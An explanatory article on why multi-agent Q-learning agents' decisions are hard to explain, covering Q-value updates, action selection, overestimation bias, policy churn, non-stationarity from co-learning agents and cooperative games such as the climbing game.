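# Why the Decisions of Multi-Agent Q-Learners Trained on Shaped Rewards Are Hard to Explain

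## What is a Q-learning agent, and what would explain its decision?

Reinforcement learning is a way of training software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents do this at once in a shared environment, such as a video game or a market where each agent sets a price. The reward an agent receives for an action then depends partly on what the others are doing.

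Many of these agents use Q-learning, an algorithm that Christopher Watkins described in his 1989 doctoral thesis. A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate of future reward for each available action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Its decisions are hard to explain, even though it makes them by comparing a few numbers, because those numbers carry very little information about where they came from.

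### States, observations and values

One early example is the experiment in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, 1993), which placed hunters and randomly moving prey on a grid. At every time step, each hunter moves up, down, left or right. It receives a reward for capturing a prey and a small penalty for every move without a capture.

The state of this world is the position of every hunter and every prey, but each hunter has only a limited visual field. Its local observation is the relative position of the nearest prey inside that field. For example, (−2, 2) stands for a prey in the lower left corner. If no prey is in view, the hunter always receives the same default observation. An agent with a limited view can often do better by remembering its history, which is the sequence of its own past actions and observations. Amato (2024) warns in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent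 Reinforcement Learning* that some papers write "state" when they mean an observation or a history. The difference matters for explanation because a fact that never reached the agent cannot have been an input to its choice.

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action from what it observes. The return is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps ahead counts as 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the return from taking a given action in a given state and following its policy afterwards. The greedy action is the one with the highest Q-value.

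A Q-value is therefore a forecast that depends on the agent's own later actions. The Q-value for "left" may be high only because of something the agent usually does ten steps later, even if moving left brings no reward itself.

### The update

The agent starts with arbitrary Q-values and corrects them as it goes. After each step it has the state s it was in, the action a it took, the reward r it received and the next state s′. Q-learning combines them as follows:

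Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest Q-value in the next state. Suppose the old Q-value is 2, the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, max Q(s′, a′) is 4 and α is 0.5. The new estimate of the action's value is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, which is 2.6 above the old value. The agent moves the Q-value half of the way to this estimate, to 2 + 0.5 × 2.6 = 3.3.

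*Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) gives the same rule as a weighted average, here 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4.6. Each update at this learning rate halves the weight of the old value, so after ten updates the original 2 has a weight of less than a thousandth. A Q-value is therefore a running average over everything that followed the action in training, with recent experience counting most.

The "best next value" of 4 is itself only an estimate, so the agent corrects one guess with the help of another. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through a tiny case. Three cells, S1 to S3, stand in a column, and the agent can move up or down. Leaving the column at the bottom brings a reward of 1, and every other move brings 0. All Q-values start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the learning rate is 1, so each new estimate simply replaces the old one. The Q-values for moving down develop like this:

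| After episode | S1, down | S2, down | S3, down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The reward's effect on the table's values spreads backwards, in this run by one cell per episode. By the end, the agent in S1 has a good reason to go down, because the reward lies that way. But its table entry for that move is just the number 0.81, which does not record the exit, the two cells in between or the reward of 1.

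Watkins and Dayan proved that the Q-values converge to those of an optimal policy if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, the rewards are bounded, the learning rates shrink in a suitable way, and the agent stores its values in a look-up table. The proof also assumes that the average reward and the probability of reaching each next state depend only on the current state and the agent's own action. Other agents that are still learning break this assumption, a problem called non-stationarity.

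### From table to network

A table needs an entry for every action in every state, so it soon becomes unmanageable. An agent that distinguishes ten observations and remembers the last five already faces 100,000 possible sequences. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, a function with adjustable parameters that takes the state or the history as input and outputs a Q-value for every action in one pass. Training adjusts these parameters slightly to reduce the squared difference between the network's current Q-value and the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), rather than overwriting a single entry.

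The best-known version is the deep Q-network that Mnih and colleagues published in 2015, which learned to play Atari games from screen images. To steady the training, the algorithm draws at random from a store of past experience and uses an older copy of the network to compute the target values. For agents that see only part of the state, designers often add recurrent layers, which carry a compressed version of the history from step to step.

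An agent with a network still chooses by comparing Q-values, but no single place in the network holds any one of them. An update to a table changes one cell, whereas an update to a network can change the Q-values of situations that were not part of the experience that prompted it, including some the agent has never met. The convergence proof for tables does not apply to networks either, and Watkins had already shown in 1989 that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly with representations other than a table.

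### Independent Q-learning

The simplest way to use Q-learning with several agents is independent Q-learning, in which each agent runs the standard algorithm and treats the other agents as part of the environment. The method goes back to 1993, when Tan used independent learners as the benchmark for hunter agents that shared observations, experience or policies.

The independent hunters did clearly better than hunters moving at random, but they struggled in a harder task with two prey on the grid, where a capture took two hunters. Each hunter tended to learn to head straight for a prey. They succeeded if both happened to choose the same one, but otherwise failed and were penalized. Tan thought this happened because independent hunters "ignore each other". A hunter's observation was the same whether its partner stood next to it or at the far end of the grid, so a single Q-value had to cover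 both situations. Hunters that could also observe their partner learned more slowly at first, since they had far more situations to tell apart, but then overtook the independent ones.

Researchers kept using independent learning when they moved to neural networks. *Learning Independently from Causality in Multi-Agent Environments* (2023) traces it from Tan through the deep Q-network to Tampuu and colleagues, who in 2015 gave each independent learner its own deep Q-network. Amato judges that the approach is very simple but can perform well, and it remains the basis for other methods in which agents train without central coordination.

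### What people want to know

Suppose that a hunter moves left and the prey gets away. "Why did it do that?" can be a request for several different things.

The person may want to know why the hunter went left rather than up. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025), a checklist for specifying and assessing what a system can explain, treats such contrastive questions as a separate type. It cites work arguing that people naturally ask "why" in this way, even when they don't state the alternative. An answer is a local explanation, which means it explains one decision on one occasion.

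Someone deciding whether to use the hunters at all is less interested in that one move than in what the policy does in general, such as whether the hunters tend to split up or what they do when no prey is in view. That person needs a global explanation, which covers the whole policy in less detail.

After a failure, people often want to know which agent or which decision caused it. Perhaps the hunter's move to the left was harmless, and its partner had already spoiled the hunt five steps earlier. Finding out requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if one thing had been different (a counterfactual), which depends on the environment and the other agents as much as on the hunter.

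Alternatively, the hunter may have done exactly what its training encouraged. If an engineer had added a bonus for staying close to prey, a hunter might learn to trail its prey and never catch it. An explanation would then have to mention the bonus, which is part of the training set-up and may no longer exist when the hunter moves.

Research has concentrated on some of these questions more than others. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by what they try to explain: a policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a single action. All of these concern what an agent does. Dividing responsibility for a result among several agents is a separate problem with its own methods, and a good answer to one question can be useless for another. For example, "Left had a Q-value of 3.3 and up had 3.1" is a correct but thin answer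 to why an agent moved left rather than up, and it doesn't help someone asking which agent was responsible for losing the prey.

### Faithful and convincing explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches what actually produced the behaviour, and an unfaithful explanation can easily be convincing. Suppose two of Tan's independent hunters, which cannot observe each other, close in on a prey from opposite sides. An onlooker would probably say that the one on the left was holding its side while its partner came round. That explanation is natural but false. The partner's habits may well have shaped the hunter's Q-values during training, but the partner's position at that moment played no part in the choice.

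Winikoff and colleagues call this requirement "veracity" and put it ahead of every other property of an explanation on their scoresheet. They point out that an invented explanation can mislead and may be worse than none. They consider it safest to generate explanations from the component that makes the decisions, or from a log of what it did and which factors it used. The alternative is to build a second, more readable model and explain that, but the explanation may contain reasons that played no part in the original's decisions, so someone has to check that the two models match. One check they propose is to run the system on hypothetical cases and see whether changing the supposed reason changes the behaviour. The onlooker's story fails this check because moving the partner does not change the hunter's Q-values if the hunter's own observation stays the same.

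Many explanations of Q-learning agents are post-hoc, meaning that someone produces them after training without changing the policy. Such an explanation can be perfectly faithful to the policy, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this, and a fluent explanation is much easier to produce than a tested one.

### What is hidden

Most of the difficulty of explaining a Q-learning agent's decisions is present even when its Q-values fit in a table small enough to print on a page. Saulières attributes the opacity of recent AI models notably to deep neural networks, but for Q-learning agents these account for only part of the difficulty.

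Anyone who has an agent's Q-values and current observation can work out which action is greedy and by how much its value exceeds the runner-up's (the action gap). They can therefore predict what the agent will do, except for the random moves that many agents make to explore. If a network computes the Q-values, the calculation is longer, but anyone with the parameters can still inspect every step. Nobody can tell from the Q-values alone why they are what they are, because each one depends on the training history, the reward design and the behaviour of other agents, and different combinations of the three can produce the same value.

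Murphy's column of cells shows how the Q-table loses the training history. After the second episode, both Q-values in S1 are 0. For moving up, 0 is correct, because that exit gives no reward. For moving down, the correct value is 0.81, and the 0 only means that the reward has not yet propagated back to S1. From the table alone, a reader can't tell whether an action is worth nothing or the agent has not yet learned its value.

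The reward enters the update as a single number, r, so its design cannot be recovered from the new Q-value. In the worked example, a reward of 1 and a best next value of 4 gave a target of 4.6 and a new Q-value of 3.3. A reward of 2.8 and a best next value of 2 would have given the same target and the same new Q-value. The result is also the same whether the reward came from the task or from a bonus that a designer added to speed up learning.

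Amato shows that an independent learner's Q-value for an action averages over whatever the other agents were doing when it took that action in training. A hunter whose partner usually came along will have learned a high value for approaching prey, and that value will be just as high when the partner stays away.

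## How do Q-values decide which action is taken?

An agent needs a selection rule to turn the Q-values for the current state into an action. Three rules are common, and the same Q-values can lead to quite different behaviour under each.

### Selection rules

A greedy agent takes the greedy action every time:

a = argmax Q(s, a)

Such an agent never tries the alternatives, so it can't find out that it has underrated one of them. Designers therefore usually add some randomness during training. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent takes the greedy action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks uniformly at random from all the actions, including the greedy one. With m actions, the agent takes the greedy action with probability 1 − ε + ε/m and each of the others with probability ε/m.

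The softmax rule, also known as Boltzmann selection, gives every action a probability that grows with its Q-value:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

The sum runs over all actions b. The temperature τ is a positive number that the designer sets. At a very high temperature all actions are about equally likely, and near zero the agent is almost greedy.

Suppose an agent has Q-values of 4.10 for left, 4.05 for up and 1.20 for right. The rules give these probabilities:

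| Rule | Left (4.10) | Up (4.05) | Right (1.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 0.933 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Softmax, τ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Softmax, τ = 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

The ε-greedy rule depends only on which action has the highest Q-value. Up is almost as good as left, but the agent takes up as rarely as it takes right. Murphy compares ε-greedy with softmax for a choice between two actions. At ε = 0.1, an ε-greedy agent takes the better action with probability 0.95, whether the Q-values are 9 and 1 or 5.10 and 4.90. A softmax agent at temperature 1 takes it almost always in the first case and with probability 0.55 in the second.

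An error in a Q-value also affects the rules differently. Suppose the estimate for up is 0.06 too low. With the correct value of 4.11, up would be the greedy action, and the probability of left under ε-greedy would fall from 0.933 to 0.033. Under softmax at temperature 1, it would fall only from 0.50 to 0.48.

### What the action gap means

The action gap in this example, 4.10 − 4.05 = 0.05, estimates how much return the agent would lose by going up instead of left once and then following its policy. Gaps are often small because only one move differs and later moves can make up for it. For example, a hunter that goes up and then left usually ends in the same cell as one that goes left and then up.

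The Q-learning update does not record how often the agent tried an action or how much the results varied, so a large gap between Q-values doesn't indicate confidence. The gap of 2.90 between left and right could come from thousands of attempts or from two. The softmax probabilities don't indicate confidence either, because 0.50 is the probability that the agent goes left, not the probability that left is the best move.

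The size of the gap also depends on the reward scale and discount factor the designer chooses. Doubling every reward doubles the correct Q-values and the gaps between them without changing the best action. In the middle cell of Murphy's three-cell column, the correct value at γ = 0.9 is 0.9 for moving down towards the reward and 0.73 for moving up, since the agent can still turn round and collect the reward later. This leaves a gap of 0.17. Without discounting (γ = 1), both moves are worth 1 and the gap disappears, even though the reward is the same.

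The gap between the Q-values also doesn't explain why going left is rated higher. The extra 0.05 might come from an estimation error, a slightly quicker capture or a slightly lower risk of a penalty. Reward decomposition, covered in a later section, is meant to separate the last two.

### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

Some errors in Q-values are systematic. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, but the agent independently estimates each at +1 or −1 with equal chance. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two has an expected value of 0.5, because it is +1 in three of the four equally likely cases and −1 only when both estimates are −1.

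This effect is called maximisation bias, and Q-learning is prone to it because every update uses the highest Q-value in the next state. In the example, a discount factor of 0.9 would make the target 0.45 too high on average, and later updates would carry the excess back to earlier states just as they carry real rewards.

Thrun and Schwartz first analysed the problem in 1993. They showed that if the errors are spread evenly between −e and e, the target is too high by up to γe(m − 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of actions. That is about 0.33γe with two actions and 0.89γe with 18, the size of the full Atari action set. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver proved a more general result in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015). If all actions in a state are equally good, and the errors in their estimates average zero with a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by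 at least √(C/(m − 1)). This holds whether the errors come from random rewards, a network that fits the values badly, or an environment that keeps changing, as it does when other agents are learning.

If all Q-values were too high by the same amount, the ranking of actions would not change, but some are more inflated than others. Murphy gives an example in which going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left also brings 0 at first, but then the agent must choose among many actions whose rewards average −0.1 and vary widely. Right is therefore the better choice. After a few attempts, however, some action on the left will have given a high reward by chance. Taking the maximum selects that action's estimate, so left can look better than right. "It went left because it predicted more reward there" would then be a faithful explanation of the agent's choice, even though the prediction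 is wrong.

Van Hasselt proposed a remedy in 2010, called Double Q-learning. The agent keeps two sets of Q-values, Q₁ and Q₂, and each experience updates only one of them. To update Q₁, the algorithm uses Q₁ to pick the best next action but takes that action's value from Q₂:

target = r + γ Q₂(s′, argmax Q₁(s′, a′))

If Q₁ overestimates an action's value by chance, Q₂ probably doesn't have the same error. In the example with estimates of +1 and −1, using an independent second set of estimates lowers the expected value from 0.5 to 0, the correct value.

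For deep Q-networks, van Hasselt and colleagues used Double DQN, a version that needs less computation because it replaces Q₂ with the older copy of the network that already helps compute the targets. They showed that the original deep Q-network had predicted more reward than it then collected. In two Atari games where the overestimation was extreme, its scores fell when the overestimation began. Double DQN gave more accurate values and better scores on several games.

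Double DQN did not remove the bias, because an older copy of a network shares many of the network's errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) compared Q-values with the returns that agents achieved and found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. Training two Q-functions reduced the overestimation in 42 of them, but when the two had entirely separate networks, the estimates were often too low. Anyone who wants to quote a Q-value as a forecast should make the same comparison first. Even if Q-values match returns on average, they could still rank the two best actions in a particular state in the wrong order.

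### Policy churn

Close choices can also change during training, much faster than specialists expected. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reports that in a typical run of a deep Q-network on Atari, the greedy action changes in 10% of states after about one update. The median guess among more than 50 practitioners was 1,000 updates.

The researchers trained two agents on 15 Atari games: Double DQN and a variant of R2D2, a larger agent with recurrent layers. They sampled states from each agent's store of past experience and measured how often a single update changed the greedy action. On average, it changed in about 9% of states for Double DQN and 6% for R2D2. A Double DQN update uses only 32 remembered steps, so most of the affected states were unrelated to the experience that prompted the change. At a rate of 10%, the greedy action in the average state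 would change a million times over ten million updates.

Much of this churn did not improve the policy. In Pong, about 5% of greedy actions still changed with every update after the agent's performance had levelled off, arguably at the optimum. The agent could keep playing well because many choices hardly matter. In Catch, a toy game in which a paddle must meet a falling ball, late changes occurred mostly in states where several actions were equally good. Churn also fell when Schaul and colleagues used a training method that widens action gaps. On Atari, however, most switches were not between duplicate actions.

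To find the cause, they trained agents normally for a while and then changed one part of the set-up. Churn changed little when they kept the distribution of training data fixed or when they replaced the estimated targets with observed returns. It dropped sharply only when they replaced deep learning with a linear function. They concluded that the likely cause is a combination of noisy updates and a network in which each update can affect every state and action. The preferred action can also keep switching when Q-values are stored in a table. If two almost equal Q-values are both rising and the agent updates them in turn, the one it updated last can always be higher. Such reversals also matter for the pricing agents discussed later, which play repeated games.

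In *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, Tang and Berseth (2024) describe how changes to greedy actions outside the training batch feed into later updates, so errors can compound. Their remedy, CHAIN, draws a second batch of remembered steps and penalizes changes in the network's Q-values on those steps since the previous update. The penalty improved Double DQN's scores on simplified Atari games and made the greedy action much more stable in Breakout, the game for which they reported churn.

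The finding that less churn helped is compatible with Schaul and colleagues' finding that churn is useful for exploration, because exploration needs far less churn than ordinary training produces. Their Double DQN agents often learned well with ε set to 0, but performance collapsed in most games when the researchers also removed churn from the agents' behaviour. However, an agent that acted on a copy of its network refreshed only about every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit.

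The last training update can therefore decide a close choice. At the rates measured on Atari, stopping training one update earlier could have changed the greedy action in one out of every ten or twenty states. In those states, a full explanation of why the agent chose left rather than up would have to include which remembered steps the algorithm happened to draw last.

The stopping point is often arbitrary too. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) notes that many implementations return the final policy. In its experiments, common ways of selecting a policy could return one considerably worse than the best reached in training. The experiments used an actor-critic method, which trains a policy directly alongside its value estimates, so the size of the gap may differ for Q-learning.

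One easy check is to save a copy of the network after each of several late updates and compare the copies' greedy actions in the state of interest. If the greedy action is left in some copies and up in others, training has not settled on either, and an explanation of why left is better is probably explaining noise. Agreement is weaker evidence, since all the copies come from one run and may share the same errors.

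Separate training runs can differ even more. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that softmax selection can limit this difference. If two runs' Q-values in a state differ by at most d, and both runs use the same temperature of at least d/κ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their action probabilities (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) is at most 2κ. Greedy selection has no such bound, because an arbitrarily small difference in Q-values can reverse a close choice. They also built a training method that raises the temperature where two estimates of the Q-values disagree and lowers it as they converge. On 18 simulated control tasks, the method cut the divergence between runs by up to a factor of about 100, but learning was somewhat slower.

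### Random actions and logs

When an ε-greedy agent explores, it chooses its action at random, and its Q-values have no influence on the choice. The agent in the example goes right this way about once in 30 visits to the state, though an onlooker might suppose that it was trying to cut off a prey's escape. Murphy describes a variant in which the agent repeats a randomly chosen action for several steps, so a single draw can move it steadily across the grid as if it had a plan.

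Comparing the actions with the trained agent's Q-values afterwards can't reliably identify exploratory moves. Churn can change which action is greedy after a move is made, so a greedy move may later look random, or a random move greedy. A random draw can also land on the greedy action, as it does a third of the time in the example. The log therefore has to record, at each step, whether the agent was exploring and which Q-values it was using.

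Under softmax selection, the agent draws every action at random, so the log should record the action probabilities, since there are no separate exploratory moves to mark. A reader can use these probabilities to explain why left and up were about equally likely, but the agent went left on this occasion only because of the random number drawn.

In a multi-agent system, each agent needs its own log. If five agents explore independently at ε = 0.1, at least one of them picks its action at random in about 41% of time steps.

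## What does a Q-value measure when the other agents are learning too?

An independent learner's Q-values average over the other agents' behaviour in training, so the return they are meant to estimate changes as the others learn. Because of this non-stationarity, Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof does not apply.

### The effective transition rule

Suppose that agent i takes action aᵢ in state s while the others take the combination of actions a₋ᵢ. The environment then moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ). This rule never changes, but agent i does not observe a₋ᵢ. From its position, the probability of reaching s′ is an average over whatever the others might do:

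Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

The sum runs over all combinations of the others' actions, and π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) is the probability that their current policies produce a given combination. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, calls this average the effective transition kernel. Agent i's expected reward is an average of the same kind. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put the two together in an equation for the correct Q-values, given the others' policies:

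Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) [ r(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) max Qᵢ(s′, a′) ]

If the other agents stop learning, their policies π₋ᵢ stay constant and agent i faces an ordinary single-agent problem. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) bases its algorithm on this fact. Otherwise, each update the others make gives agent i a slightly different problem. *Reinforcing the World's Edge* (2026) describes this as a fixed joint game in which one agent passes through a sequence of single-agent problems. When the updates are smooth and bounded, the problem changes more as the other agents' learning rate increases. An agent's expected return can therefore change while its own policy and the environment stay the same, as Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*.

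For example, suppose a hunt ends when a hunter approaches the prey, with a reward of 1 if its partner comes along and −0.1 if the partner stays away. When the partner comes along 90% of the time, approaching is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.89. If the partner then learns to come along only 20% of the time, the correct value falls to 0.12. At a learning rate of 0.1, the hunter's Q-value is still about 0.39 on average after ten more approaches. If waiting is worth 0.3, the hunter needs about 14 approaches before waiting becomes its greedy action. Until then, "it approached because approaching had the higher Q-value" is true, but that Q-value still reflects the partner's earlier behavior.

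A Q-value also averages over the partner's random moves. If the partner's exploration rate ε falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the hunter's effective transition rule changes even if the partner's greedy actions stay the same. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, note that an independent learner cannot tell whether its results changed because a teammate has a new policy, a teammate explored, or the game itself is random. Designers usually switch exploration off after training, so some of the outcomes a Q-value averages over may never happen again.

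When agents have limited observations, each acts on its own history, so agent i's Q-value also averages over what the others are likely to have seen, given what agent i has seen. Foerster and colleagues derived the equation for this case and judged several of its terms intractable.

### Replayed experience

In a multi-agent system, a deep Q-network's store of past experience contains steps from games with earlier versions of the other agents. Each step correctly sampled the effective transition rule at the time, but that rule has since changed as those agents learned. An agent that learns only from recent steps can gradually track its partners, while one that keeps replaying old steps learns, in effect, a response to all their past policies at once.

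Foerster and colleagues measured how much this matters in small battles from the video game StarCraft. Teams of three or five marines fought an equal number of computer-controlled marines. Each marine on the team was controlled by a separate agent that observed only the area around it. Agents that replayed stored experience did better in every case than agents that didn't. Without replay, the networks overfitted to the greedy policy once exploration became rare, and then handled unfamiliar situations badly. Outdated experience was apparently less harmful than experience with too little variety.

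They also tried two corrections. The first, importance sampling, stores the probability that the other agents' policies gave to their actions, then weights each remembered step by the current probability divided by the stored one. If the others took their actions with probability 0.5 then and would take them with probability 0.05 now, the step gets a weight of 0.1. This helped only slightly, partly because most weights became tiny as exploration fell. The second adds a "fingerprint" to each observation, made up of the training episode number and the exploration rate ε at the time, so that the network can tell early experience from late. It greatly improved networks without memory.

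Recurrent networks gained less, and in the three-marine battles they gained nothing from either correction. They could already partly infer the stage of training from their observations, since many random-looking moves by teammates suggest an episode from early in training. Foerster and colleagues could predict ε fairly well from the internal state of a recurrent network that had never received a fingerprint.

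With a fingerprint, the network gave the same initial observation a higher value when the ε in its input was lower, because teammates had been more competent when ε was low. An action in that situation therefore had a separate Q-value for each stage of the teammates' training.

### The climbing game

The effect of averaging is easiest to see in a game with one state and no future. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, introduced the climbing game, in which two agents, A and B, each choose one of three actions and both receive the same reward:

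| | a0 | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b0 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| b1 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| b2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best joint action is a0 with b0, for a reward of 11. At the start of training, however, both agents explore almost at random. If A picks each action a third of the time, B's Q-value for b0 tends towards (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33. For b1 it tends towards −5.67, and for b2 towards 1.67. B therefore learns to avoid b0, even though it is part of the best joint action. A likewise learns to avoid a0, because its averages are −6.33 for a0, −7.67 for a1 and 3.67 for a2.

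Claus and Boutilier followed two independent learners through the rest of the game. The agents first settled on a2 and b2, which pays 5. While A kept playing a2, B occasionally explored and found that b1 paid 6, so it switched. Against b1, a1 pays 7 and a2 pays 6, so A switched too. The agents then stayed at a1 and b1, which is a Nash equilibrium because neither agent gains by changing its policy alone. Both would have to change at once to reach 11, and an agent that makes its change alone gets −30.

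B's correct Q-values at different points in this history are as follows:

| What A does | b0 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 |
| Always plays a2 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Always plays a1 | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Always plays a0 | 11 | −30 | 0 |

The value of b0 ranges from −30 to 11 although the rewards never change. If A divides its remaining choices equally between a1 and a2, it has to play a0 more than about 61% of the time before b0 becomes B's greedy action. A would do that only if B were already playing b0 often.

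Letting B observe A's actions helps surprisingly little. B can then learn a separate value for each joint action, including the one that yields 11, but it still has to choose its own action by weighting those values by its estimate of how often A plays each action. In Claus and Boutilier's experiments, these joint-action learners performed much like independent ones.

How the agents explore can matter as much as the rewards. In a related "penalty game", two joint actions give a reward of 10, a safe one gives 2, and two others give a penalty k. Claus and Boutilier expected agents facing a penalty of −100 to settle on the safe action almost every time. When Matignon and colleagues tuned the exploration schedule for the same penalty, ordinary independent Q-learning found a best joint action in 97% of 500 trials. They also found that changing one setting of the schedule could make the agents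 fail. An explanation of why an agent plays safe may therefore need to include how quickly its partner stopped exploring. In the climbing game, tuning raised the success rate to only 16%.

### Optimistic learners

One remedy is to make agents less sensitive to bad results, on the assumption that a teammate's exploration probably caused them. Distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller proposed in 2000, is the most extreme version. It raises a Q-value after a good result but never lowers it after a bad one. B's value for b0 then rises to 11 as soon as A plays a0, and the penalties of −30 have no effect.

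Hysteretic Q-learning is a milder version by Matignon and colleagues. It uses the ordinary update with two learning rates, a larger one, α, when the new estimate is above the old Q-value and a smaller one, β, when it is below. Suppose α is 0.1, β is 0.01 and A picks at random. B's Q-value for b0 settles around the point where the rare large increases balance the frequent small decreases:

0.1 × (11 − Q) = 0.01 × (Q + 30) + 0.01 × (Q − 0)

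The solution for b0 is about 6.67. The same calculation gives 4.76 for b1 and 4.17 for b2, so b0 is now the greedy action, even against a random partner.

Lenient learning, which Panait and colleagues proposed in 2006, makes the optimism temporary. Agents ignore most low rewards at first, when their teammates' choices are mostly poor, and ignore fewer as they gain experience with an action. Matignon and colleagues note that this requires tuning two interacting schedules, one for leniency and one for exploration.

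Optimism becomes a problem when the rewards themselves are random, because the agent also ignores bad luck. In a partly noisy version of the climbing game, the joint action of a1 and b1 pays one of two amounts with equal probability, for an average of 7. If these amounts were 14 and 0, a distributed learner would value b1 at 14. The hysteretic learner above would settle near 12.7 while A played a1. Both values exceed the 11 that the best joint action pays every time. Matignon and colleagues ran 500 trials per combination and counted how often the greedy actions ended up at the best joint action:

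| Algorithm | No noise | Partly noisy | Fully noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 16% | – | – |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 7% | – |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 58% |

A dash marks an untested combination. Recursive FMQ, the paper's own algorithm, estimates how often an action's highest reward recurs and uses this frequency to mix the highest reward with the average. It did best but only works in single-state games.

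These methods also change what a Q-value means. Against a random partner, b0 returns −6.33 on average, yet the hysteretic learner's Q-value for it is 6.67. This Q-value is closer to what b0 could return with a cooperative partner than to a forecast of what it will return. Anyone who quotes it in an explanation needs to know which update rule produced it.

### Many agents on a grid

Yamaguchi studied the same problem on a larger scale. The agents moved on square grids with sides of 8, 16, 24 or 32 cells and had to reach a single goal. They received a reward of 1 for reaching it and a penalty of 0.005 for every step. Agents occupied between about 3% and 50% of the cells. Yamaguchi tested 19 combinations of grid size and density, each with 50 random seeds and up to 1,500 training episodes.

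The experiment used two measures. One was the share of test episodes in which every agent reached the goal. The other was a stability score based on how much the difference between the Q-values and their training targets varied, which Yamaguchi took as a sign of how fast the effective transition rule was changing. Together they suggested three regimes:

- On small, sparse grids, the agents coordinated reliably and learning was stable.
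- In a fragile middle region, coordination repeatedly appeared and collapsed.
- On larger or more crowded grids, the agents got in each other's way and hardly ever all reached the goal.

The number of agents alone did not decide the outcome. Coordination improved steadily with 16 agents on the 16 × 16 grid, but it repeatedly collapsed and recovered with 18 agents on the 24 × 24 grid.

Yamaguchi then removed each agent's identification number from its input. The three regimes disappeared in this test, which used 25 seeds on the two smaller grids. Success and stability hardly varied with density, and the agents did not coordinate at any density. Yamaguchi concluded that small differences between agents drive the changes in the effective transition rule, and that these changes produce the regimes.

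The result is less general than it sounds because the agents shared one network and one replay store, so the identification number was the only built-in difference between them. Strictly independent learners have separate networks, and deleting one input would not make them identical. Removing the number also didn't make the environment stationary, although the paper's abstract suggests it did. The agents still shared a policy that changed during training, and by the paper's own decomposition, the removal eliminated only the drift that came from differences between agents. The network updates also became several times larger at the same time, which could itself have prevented coordination.

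The stability score is also an indirect measure, because random rewards and a poorly fitting network can make the training errors vary too. On the two larger grids, the errors often varied little even where the agents were jammed, so steady Q-values are not evidence that agents have learned to work together. The experiment is good evidence that the same learning rule can lead to very different behaviour depending on how many others are learning nearby, but it is weaker evidence for one particular cause.

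### When learning is guaranteed to settle

Computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in finite games without states (Etesami, 2026, *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains*), so probably no learning rule can find one efficiently in every game. The existing guarantees therefore cover games with a special structure, and most are for algorithms other than plain independent Q-learning.

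Claus and Boutilier proved that plain Q-learners converge to an equilibrium in repeated games with a single state and a reward shared by all agents. The proof requires exploration to fade in a suitable way while every agent keeps trying all its actions. The equilibrium can still be a poor one, as the climbing game shows. Claus and Boutilier also doubted that the result had much practical value in complicated games, because fading exploration makes each switch to a better joint action slower than the last.

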